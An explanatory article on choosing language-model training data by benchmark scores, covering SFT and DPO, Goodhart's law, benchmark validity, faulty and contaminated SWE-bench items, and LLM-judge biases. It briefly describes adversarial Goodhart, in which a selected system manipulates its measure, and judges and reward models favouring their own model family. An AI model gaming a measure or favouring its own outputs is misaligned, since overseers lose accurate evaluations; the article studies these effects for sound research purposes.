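# Benchmark scores as a guide to choosing training data for language models

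## How benchmark scores decide what a model is trained on

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from an enormous body of text. In post-training, it learns from far fewer examples to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. People once wrote most of these examples by hand, but other language models now supply a large share of them. Developers therefore have to choose which models' responses to train on, and they usually do so by comparing the models' benchmark scores.

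A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic word problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a length limit. Open-ended requests have no single right answer, so benchmarks for them compare responses. AlpacaEval 2, for example, has 805 instructions and uses a GPT model to judge whether the tested model's response is better than GPT-4 Turbo's.

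An aggregate score is the average of a model's results over several benchmarks. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, averaged eleven, covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, instruction following, truthfulness and coding. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct scored 57.5, and a larger model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 57.2. Despite their similar averages, the two models differed widely on individual benchmarks. On MATH, a mathematics benchmark, Qwen scored 63.1 and Tülu 31.2, while on DROP, a test of reading comprehension, Qwen scored 31.5 and Tülu 61.2.

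### Training on responses and on pairs of responses

The simplest way to use a response is to have a model copy it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) a developer collects a response to each of many prompts and trains the model to reproduce those responses token by token. The model that supplies the responses is the teacher, and the model in training is the student. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

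$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the teacher's response, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student, with its current parameters $\theta$, would produce $y$ given $x$. The loss falls as that probability rises. The formula doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones, so minimizing the loss trains the student to imitate everything in the dataset, including the mistakes.

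A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". In the older method of learning from such pairs, developers first fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical reward for how good it is, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with high rewards. The reward model usually uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. That probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 73% when the first response's reward is higher by 1.

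Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can do without the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs themselves. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

Here $s_w$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the student's probability of producing the chosen response to a reference model's probability of producing it, and $s_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected response. The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the student from before this stage. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the student close to the copy. At the first step the student and the copy are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss for every pair is log 2,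 or about 0.69. The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the student currently ranks in the wrong order have more influence on each update.

Because the loss compares the chosen response with the rejected one, a mediocre chosen response may still be useful if the rejected one is worse. The loss has no term for how much better the chosen response is, so a pair with one excellent and one dreadful answer enters the formula in the same way as a near tie.

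In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, people supply the labels by comparing two responses sampled from the student's starting version. Many developers now use an LLM judge instead, which is a language model prompted to rate responses or to pick the better of two.

### The Tülu 3 recipe

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives the full post-training recipe, with data and code, for a family of models that the Allen Institute built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The recipe's preference stage depends heavily on strong models. For the 8-billion-parameter student, the team assembled about 271,000 prompts and collected four responses to each from a pool of models that included Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The team paired the highest-rated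 response to each prompt, as the chosen one, with a lower-rated response, as the rejected one, and trained the student on these pairs with DPO.

Geng and colleagues put the cost of the GPT-4o ratings at about $10,000, or a little under four cents a prompt. They also point out that the models that generate the best responses and the model that grades them are all much stronger than the student, so a developer without access to stronger models could not follow the recipe.

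### Three uses of a score

The most familiar use of a benchmark score is to choose a teacher, the model whose responses another model is trained on. Xu and colleagues say the common approach is to take responses from models that excel in benchmark evaluations. Their example is Meta's Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which was trained on responses from Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, the largest model in its family. Other factors usually affect the choice too. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) generated much of the SFT data for Olmo 3, a later model family from the Allen Institute, with two prominent reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. For part of the mathematics data, they chose QwQ-32B because it had already produced the responses in the dataset they were extending.

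Developers can also use scores to label preference pairs. If one model is stronger overall than another, a developer can mark its response as chosen and the weaker model's as rejected without anyone reading either. Geng and colleagues did this with the Tülu 3 prompts, using responses from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct as chosen and responses from the 1.5B version as rejected. They assumed the larger model was better, and the aggregate scores, 57.5 and 45.8, put the two models in the same order. Each label is still a guess, and they acknowledge that the smaller model's response will sometimes be better. Ettinger and colleagues built the preference data for their reasoning model the same way, but with models much further apart in size, choosing responses from Qwen 3 32B over those from Qwen 3 0.6B.

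In the third use, the developer scores the student model. The developer trains otherwise identical models on different datasets, a procedure known as data ablation, and keeps the data whose model scores best. For Olmo 3, the team first trained a model on 100,000 reasoning examples, and it averaged 39.2 over nine benchmarks. The team then trained further models, each with up to 100,000 examples from one additional source. Adding a set of verified synthetic problems raised the average to 47.3, while swapping the code examples in the base mix for a different collection lowered it to 34.5. The team did not choose by the averages alone. Adding a set of instruction-following examples raised the IFEval result from 35.7 to 70.4 but cut one coding result from 35.4 to 25.0. Since nearly every source helped on some benchmark, the team kept a portion of each one it had tested. It also asked candidate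 models informal questions, in what it calls "vibe tests", before choosing a final version.

Developers have good practical reasons to rely on benchmark scores. Published scores are free to look up and available before anyone has trained a student. The direct alternative is to train one student per candidate teacher and compare the results. Xu and colleagues, who did this with twenty teachers and five small students, say that finding the best teacher this way takes a lot of computation. Most developers could not afford to do it at the scale of a finished model. Training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. Data ablation also requires a training run for every dataset, but developers limit the computation by making the runs small. They can then compare a page of scores instead of reading the responses,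 since a dataset may contain hundreds of thousands, too many for any team to read with care.

### What has to be true for selection by score to work

Between a high score and a better student lies a chain of premises, and developers seldom write them down.

1. The score measures the ability it stands for. A model with a high mark in mathematics can do mathematics, and has not simply met the test questions in its training data. The technical term for this property of a test is construct validity.
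2. The higher-scoring model gives the better response to the prompt at hand. An average over thousands of test items has to carry over to one particular request, which may resemble none of them.
3. The better response teaches the student more. Geng and colleagues call the idea that "strong data builds strong models" common wisdom in machine learning, and then argue against it. Xu and colleagues found cases in which the larger model of a family was the poorer teacher.
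4. What the student gains is what the developer wanted.

Choosing a teacher by its score needs all four. Labelling pairs by model strength can work even when both responses are poor, as long as the stronger model's response is better often enough. Data ablation measures the student after training, so it doesn't require judging whose response was better. But the score then defines success, so the result is only useful if the benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure and the developer wanted that ability.

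Developers of a model that will talk with people usually want aligned responses, which here means responses with five qualities. Helpful responses do what the user needs. Honest responses do not assert what the model has grounds to treat as false. Harmless responses do not help injure anyone. Responses free of sycophancy do not flatter users or agree with them just to please them. Calibrated responses express confidence that matches their accuracy, so about 80% of the claims made with 80% confidence are true.

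Some of these qualities concern how a model behaves more than what it knows, and a model can have the relevant knowledge and still behave badly. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should be aware of the misconception but not assert it as true in half of its answers on the subject. A test of what the model knows about the misconception would not show whether the model repeats it when a user asks about the subject in conversation. The GPT-4o ratings in the Tülu 3 recipe come closer to measuring behavior, because two of the four ratings are for honesty and truthfulness, but there is no separate rating for flattery or harmlessness.

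### Proxies and Goodhart's law

In each of its uses, the score is a proxy for something the developer cares about but cannot measure directly. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version, which opens *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, follows earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant in distinguishing four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The adversarial mechanism, in which the system being selected deliberately manipulates the measure, matters less than the others for choosing data.

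Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever proxy and goal correlate imperfectly. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone gets very tall players, few of whom are the best available. Let the measure be $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is error. Picking the candidate with the highest $M$ selects partly for high $G$ and partly for high $\xi$. If the two are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, a model that scores ten points above average is expected to be only five points above average on the goal. The top-scoring model is still the right one to pick, and a developer who knows the size of the error can discount for it, which is why *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to deal with.

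The reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. When they are normally distributed, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds only a very weak version of the law. If large errors are much more common, so that the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, $M$ and $G$ correlate negatively among the top values of $M$. The top scorers then owe their rank mostly to error, and a higher rank among them suggests a lower $G$. Errors of this kind could arise if a benchmark's questions leaked into the training data of a few models, since the errors would be large for those models and absent for the rest.

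In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the proxy beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. For example, a few bold headings can make an answer easier to read. In an artificial test, Geng and colleagues used the number of bold headings as the measure of quality and trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with DPO to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two. The average rose from 5.9 headings per response to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because data from the ordinary range contain no sign of it.

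Causal Goodhart concerns features that correlate with quality but don't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how it could arise in a reward model. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model trained on such answers may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. A developer who then selects responses by their reward will collect longer answers that are no better than the ones rejected.

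## What an aggregate benchmark score measures

Selecting by score assumes, first, that a benchmark measures the ability it stands for. When a developer picks a teacher model for its high score on MATH, the student's training prompts will contain different problems from those in the test, so the score helps only if it is evidence of general mathematical ability.

### Validity, reliability and prediction

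Psychologists call a quality such as extraversion a construct because nobody can measure it directly the way they measure height. Mathematical reasoning and honesty in a language model are constructs too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes construct validity as how well a score supports claims about the quality a benchmark is meant to measure. If construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading.

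A test is reliable if it gives consistent results, but a reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. A set of medical exam questions might rank ten models in the same order every time based only on how well they recall textbooks. It would have construct validity as a test of medical reasoning only if the models that reason better about medicine scored higher.

A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores predict performance outside the test. For a medical benchmark, this would mean that high-scoring models also do better in the clinic. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ahmed Alaa and colleagues in which scores on MedQA, a benchmark of medical knowledge, correlated only weakly with clinical performance. Bean and colleagues treat predictive validity as one aspect of construct validity, but someone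 choosing training data should distinguish the two, because a test might measure medical knowledge well and still be a poor guide to which model would make a good teacher of medicine.

Sampling error accounts for part of any score's unreliability. If a model solves 80% of a 500-item benchmark, and the items are a random sample of a larger pool, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 500}$, or about 1.8 percentage points. A gap of two or three points between two models on such a benchmark could easily be due to chance.

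### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how carefully benchmark designers establish validity, starting with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining articles and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

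Of the articles reviewed, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of a disputed concept. The reviewers single out alignment benchmarks, with harmlessness as their example. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from easily obtained datasets. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

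These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, some of which developers use heavily.

The review makes eight recommendations. Benchmark designers should define the quality precisely, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, choose items that represent the whole task, and acknowledge the limits of any dataset they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, study models' errors, and argue explicitly for the benchmark's validity. AIME, an American mathematics competition, illustrates why the choice of items matters. It doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would therefore not predict how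 well it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. GSM8K does well on several points, since its designers wrote the questions from scratch and had people check them. However, solving a word problem takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and a single accuracy figure does not separate them. Models also do markedly worse on similar, newly written questions, which suggests that some were trained on the originals. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning. A GSM8K score is therefore a more reliable guide for a developer who needs worked solutions to word problems than for one looking for a teacher model that reasons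 well in general.

### How the weights decide the ranking

An aggregate score adds a further difficulty, because someone has to decide which benchmarks to average and how much each should count. Geng and colleagues' results for two small models show how much can depend on this. Over their eleven benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct averages 57.5 and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averages 55.5. Recalculating the averages without some of the benchmarks gives the following:

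| Benchmarks averaged | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 57.5 | 55.5 |
| Ten, without MATH | 56.9 | 57.0 |
| Nine, without the two coding benchmarks | 50.5 | 50.4 |
| The eight in Geng and colleagues' smaller experiments | 61.8 | 57.8 |

Llama moves narrowly ahead if MATH is removed from the average, and the two models are practically level if coding is removed instead. Coding counts twice in the full average because HumanEval and HumanEval+ contain the same programming problems and differ in how strictly they test the solutions. The set of eight drops one of the coding benchmarks and two tests on which Llama does better, and Qwen's lead doubles from 2.0 points to 4.0.

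The arithmetic behind this is simple. If $d_k$ is Qwen's lead on benchmark $k$ and $w_k$ is that benchmark's weight, Qwen's overall lead is

$$\sum_k w_k d_k$$

An equally weighted average gives the most influence to the benchmarks on which the models differ most. Qwen leads Llama by 23.5 points on MATH and trails by 0.9 on AlpacaEval 2, so MATH affects the comparison about 26 times as much. Qwen also trails by 12.5 points on IFEval (64.0 to 76.5), so a developer who wanted responses that follow instructions closely would have reason to prefer Llama regardless of the average.

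When one model beats another on every benchmark, it has the higher aggregate score under any set of positive weights. Qwen 2.5 3B beats the 1.5B version on all eleven, though by only 0.3 points on PopQA, a test of factual recall. Geng and colleagues used this pair to label preference data, so the choice of weights did not affect which model they treated as stronger. Comparisons between models from different families are less likely to be so one-sided.

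### Faulty test items

Even on a single benchmark, some items may be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of an issue, such as a bug, and changes the code to resolve it. The model passes if the changed code passes tests that the model has not seen. Expert engineers had already reviewed the problems once to remove unfair ones from an earlier version of the benchmark.

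OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests require implementation details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description doesn't give, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description doesn't mention.

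OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, about 82 of the problems it chose were faulty, which is at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. Such faults distort rankings most near the top, because once the leading models all solve most of the sound problems, the faulty ones make up a larger share of those that still separate them. The best score had reached 80.9% by the time of the audit.

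OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them for closer inspection. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken.

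Some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro raise scores. An incomplete solution can pass if the tests cover too little of the requested feature. The top pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, at most 70% are sound, so the model that reached 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. The pass rate alone does not show whether it passed them through weak tests, lucky guesses at unstated requirements, or prior exposure to the solutions.

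Different organisations may also run somewhat different tests under the same name. The research institute Epoch AI reports its own runs of one benchmark on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, where it labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch uses the 484 of the 500 problems that it could validate on its own systems, and in February 2026 it substantially upgraded the software through which models work on them. If a developer compares one model's score from Epoch with another model's score from the company that built that model, test conditions may explain part of the difference.

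### Contamination

Contamination occurs when benchmark questions or answers appear in a model's training data. It can happen without cheating. For example, many developers train models on public code, which SWE-bench Verified also uses.

OpenAI found the first signs in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. The tests for one problem require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't call for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which software version introduced it, information that appears in the project's release notes.

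OpenAI then tested three models from different companies, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem to get each model to produce benchmark material. When an attempt appeared to succeed, a judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini recalled details of both the fix and the description. OpenAI says that exposure made success more likely, but it does not estimate how many points any model gained.

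Contamination and faulty items make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't mention, a capable model that has never seen the fix fails, while a model that has memorized the fix passes. The resulting errors favor models that have memorized the fix, and Goodhart's law has its strongest effect when errors are uneven in this way.

A model's score can also become a less accurate measure of its ability even if no questions have leaked, because developers who keep whatever techniques raise a popular benchmark's score will gradually overfit to it. Bean and colleagues consider this effectively contamination. They advise designers to keep some items private, to test for contamination when creating a benchmark, and to consider benchmarks that generate new questions.

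Contamination might also pass from a teacher to a student. Suppose a teacher has memorised a benchmark question and its answer. A developer who uses it to generate new practice problems may get the old question back, lightly reworded, with the correct answer. SFT would then make the student more likely to produce that answer, and the student's benchmark score could rise without any wider improvement. The higher score would also seem to confirm that the developer had picked a good teacher.

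Common safeguards could easily miss benchmark questions that a teacher model rewrites from memory. Some designers add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to their benchmark files so that developers can remove any document that contains it. The teacher model is unlikely to reproduce that string, and a search for exact copies would not find the reworded question.

OpenAI's audit supports the first step in this account, since it shows that models can reproduce benchmark material. But OpenAI used prompts meant to extract that material, and models may leak it much less often when a developer asks for ordinary training data. OpenAI also did not train a student model on the output, so the audit does not show how much the student's score would rise.

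### What the scores have in common

Despite these faults, benchmark scores contain a good deal of shared information. Models that score well on one test usually score well on others, which would be unlikely if each score were mostly error. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, analyses 4,395 open models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on logic, language and common sense. The average rank correlation between two tasks is 0.64, where 1 means that both tasks rank the models in the same order and 0 means no relation. Earlier studies of other models and benchmarks, which Kearns reviews, found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

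Construct validity requires two mathematics tests to correlate highly with each other, and more highly than a mathematics test does with a history quiz. Without the second condition, there is little reason to say that the tests measure mathematics in particular. They might instead measure model size, since larger models do better on almost everything. When Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count could predict, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the agreement, but a good deal remains.

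To look for the abilities behind the scores, Kearns starts from a standard tool of psychological testing, the latent factor model:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is the list of one model's scores, $f$ is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, and $L$ records how strongly each test depends on each ability. The last term, $e$, is error specific to each test, such as the effect of confusing instructions. The statistician observes only $x$ and estimates the rest from the scores of many models.

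Kearns changes the standard model in two ways and calls the result the structured capabilities model. Each ability now depends partly on the logarithm of the language model's parameter count, and scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve that starts at the accuracy of random guessing and levels off near 100%. In the standard model, a single factor, which correlates with size, accounts for 72% of the variation that the tests share. The new model divides most of the variation among three factors, which account for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning and an intuitive grasp of meaning, such as detecting sarcasm, and the third as keeping track of several steps. The third factor appears mainly in the largest language models.

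Kearns concludes that the single general factor was a stand-in for size. His own results make that less certain. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size gives nearly the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split seems to come mostly from the curve. The new model also had a lower average error than an existing method when predicting results on tasks left out of the analysis (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.64$), and about 70% of it came from one task.

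The correlations hold whichever of these models is right. They are good evidence that a high average on tests like these reflects real and fairly general ability, along with size. They provide much less evidence about the other qualities a developer may want, since, as Kearns notes, BIG-Bench Hard does not assess safety or alignment.

### Reweighting a benchmark to match a preference

If an ordinary average gives the wrong items too much weight, a developer could try to learn better weights. Gutierrez and colleagues call this benchmark alignment. They start with a ranking of models by a quality users care about, such as helpfulness, and look for weights that make the benchmark rank the models in the same order.

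They used the answers of 4,364 open models to 21,065 questions from five benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard and MATH. Each model $i$ receives a score $s_i = w^\top x_i$, where $x_i$ lists its results on the individual questions and $w$ lists the weights. For every two models in which the ranking places $i$ above $j$, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

This loss equals $-\log\sigma(s_i - s_j)$, so it has the same form as the DPO loss, with models in place of responses. Training raises the weight of questions that the preferred models tend to get right and the less preferred models tend to get wrong.

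Collecting human judgments of thousands of models would cost too much, so the team simulated the preferences. Existing reward models scored each language model's responses to the 541 prompts in IFEval, which the team excluded from the benchmark it was reweighting. These scores determined the preferred order of the models. The team then learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on models with more than 70 billion parameters. The table gives the rank correlation between the benchmark's order and the preferred order for those large models, with the reward model in brackets.

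| Preference | Ordinary aggregate | Best single task | Reweighted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty (DPA) | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The ordinary aggregate is a very weak guide to all four preferences. In the first row, it puts two models in the preferred order 54% of the time, slightly better than chance, and reweighting raises this to 78%. The answers to individual questions evidently contained information about helpfulness and honesty that the usual scoring discarded. The middle column suggests a simpler remedy, which is to use only the one task out of 52 that best matches the preference. This came much closer to the preferred order than weighting all the tasks equally.

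The size of the gain depends on which reward model supplies the preference. For the GPT2 reward model, reweighting did barely better than the best single task. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that the method needs a benchmark that has some positive relation to the preference. They also acknowledge that reward models may not capture the variety of human preferences. The experiment doesn't test whether people would rank the large models the same way.

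The method also needs a lot of data. The best results took about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, although choosing the most informative questions first reduced the number of questions to 1,500. In some trials as few as 20 models were enough, but the team found those 20 by trying many groups and keeping the best. It tried and failed to pick a good group in advance from the models' families and generations. A developer would therefore need a trustworthy ranking of many existing models before the weights could help with a new one.

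## From a model's average score to the quality of one response

A benchmark score measures a model's average performance, but a training example contains one response to one prompt. The better of two models will still sometimes write the worse response, and how often depends mainly on how much better it is overall.

### How often the stronger model's response is better

Geng and colleagues paired responses from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with responses from the 1.5B version and labelled the pairs by model size. They also labelled the same pairs with GPT-4o, using the judging method from the Tülu 3 recipe. The two sets of labels agreed on 80.5% of the pairs. At that rate, GPT-4o would reverse about 53,000 labels in a dataset of about 271,000 pairs.

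These two models are far apart, by 11.7 points in aggregate score. A simple calculation suggests what would happen with closer ones. Suppose the quality of each model's responses varies from prompt to prompt along a normal curve. Both curves have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the stronger model's average is higher by $\Delta$, and the two models' responses vary independently. The difference in quality between two responses then has mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so the stronger model's response is better with probability

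$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. For $P$ to be 80.5%, the fraction in the brackets must be 0.86, which makes $\Delta$ about $1.2\sigma$. Halving the gap lowers the fraction to 0.43 and the probability to 67%, so one label in three would be wrong. With a quarter of the gap, the stronger model's response is better only 59% of the time.

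Developers often compare models that are closer than this. Qwen 2.5 3B, for example, leads Llama 3.2 3B by only 2.0 points. If the gap in response quality shrank in proportion, which is only a guess, Qwen's response would be better than Llama's on about 56% of prompts, so always labeling Qwen's response as the better one would be only slightly more accurate than chance.

The qualities of the two models' responses are probably not independent, because a hard prompt tends to get a poor response from both. When the qualities are positively correlated, their difference varies less, so a gap smaller than $1.2\sigma$ is enough to produce 80.5%. Halving that gap still gives 67%, because the correlation affects both calculations in the same way. Using a single value of $\Delta$ for every prompt is a more serious simplification. Llama follows instructions better than Qwen but is weaker at mathematics,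 so the better label for a pair may depend on whether the prompt asks for careful formatting or a proof.

The 80.5% also depends on GPT-4o's judgment. If GPT-4o mislabelled a random 10% of the pairs, the size rule would really be right about 88% of the time. The 80.5% could also overstate the rule's accuracy. If the larger model wrote longer answers and GPT-4o favored length, the two sets of labels would often agree even if neither was a good guide to quality.

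### Scoring each response with an LLM judge

A developer can avoid relying on averages by scoring every response. An LLM judge evaluates each response directly, so it can detect mistakes by the stronger model. But its labels also contain errors. Geng and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4's agreement with human annotators was only about 65%.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared judges with people on a larger scale, using 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Leaving out ties, GPT-4o picked the same answer as the voter 67.7% of the time. But a ranking of the 20 models in the data based on GPT-4o's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from the votes.

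GPT-4o did so much better at ranking models because each model appeared in about 1,600 comparisons, enough for mistakes in its favor and mistakes against it to largely cancel out. In a single preference pair, nothing offsets a wrong label. A judge that is excellent for building a leaderboard may therefore be mediocre for labelling training data.

The figure of 67.7% understates GPT-4o's ability. Voters disagree, so no judge could match them all. Even the best judge in the comparison, which pooled several models, reached only 68.6%. Frick and colleagues therefore ran another test, using questions with objectively correct answers. They sampled many responses to each question from one model and paired correct responses with incorrect ones. Guessing would score 50%.

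Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to mathematics problems 86% of the time with the judging instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 63% of the time with those from AlpacaEval. On a set of programming problems it scored 54% and 52%, respectively, so it could barely distinguish working code from broken code with either set of instructions.

More recent judges are stronger, but their accuracy still varies by task. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the judge must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% on mathematics but 61.9% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Claude Opus 4 scored 74.9% and 41.9% on the same two tasks. Gemini's overall score of 79.5% was the highest for any general-purpose chat model among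 the leading entries.

Malik and colleagues also asked the judges to rate each response separately on a scale from 1 to 10. The judges often gave several responses to the same prompt the same rating. Ties complicate a recipe like Tülu 3's, which picks the highest-rated of four responses. If two responses tie for first place, something other than the judge's rating has to decide which one the student is trained on.

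### Length, style and family resemblance

Random labeling errors mostly slow learning down. Biases do more damage because they push thousands of pairs in the same direction, so the student learns whatever the judge is biased towards.

The best-documented bias is toward longer responses. In early versions of AlpacaEval, a model could raise its win rate by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) corrected for this by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's preference partly from the difference in length, then computing what the preference would have been with no difference. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. It makes comparisons between models fairer, but a developer who labels individual pairs with the uncorrected judge still gets the length bias.

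Frick and colleagues included a simple baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, that favours longer responses. It picked the correct response in 46% of pairs overall but in only 31% of the programming pairs, so a bias towards length would have been worse there than choosing at random.

Style has a similar effect. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared LLM judges' preferences with scores on SOS-Bench, a large collection of tests with objective answers. The judges' preferences did not correlate with measured safety, world knowledge or instruction following. They gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy or safety.

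People make the same mistake, and in one well-known case benchmarks revealed it. In 2023 many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's responses, hoping to copy its abilities cheaply. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained several such models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Crowd workers rated them as competitive with ChatGPT, but on benchmark tasks that the training data did not cover heavily, the models had closed little or none of the gap between the original open model and ChatGPT. The raters had not noticed that the models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style without its factual accuracy.

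This case supports the use of benchmark scores. A developer relying on raters' impressions would have concluded that the imitation data worked, but a test with right and wrong answers showed that it mostly didn't. The case also gives reason to be wary of model judges, since a model trained to judge from human preferences could easily pick up the raters' tendency to favor style.

Scorers can also be biased by which model wrote a response. Earlier research had found that LLM judges favor their own output, and Malik and colleagues found the same tendency in reward models, which developers usually make by retraining an existing language model. The team had many reward models rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same held for Qwen and Tülu. The effect was small but statistically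 significant, and for Tülu it appeared with each of two preference datasets used to train the reward models. A developer comparing a Qwen teacher with a Llama teacher should therefore avoid a scorer built on either.

### Choosing the scorer by its benchmark score

Reward models are popular for scoring responses because they take little compute to run. A developer can sample sixteen responses to a prompt, score them all, and keep the best. Developers usually choose a reward model by looking at its score on a benchmark for reward models. But that score is also an average, so it may not show how well the reward model will score the responses at hand.

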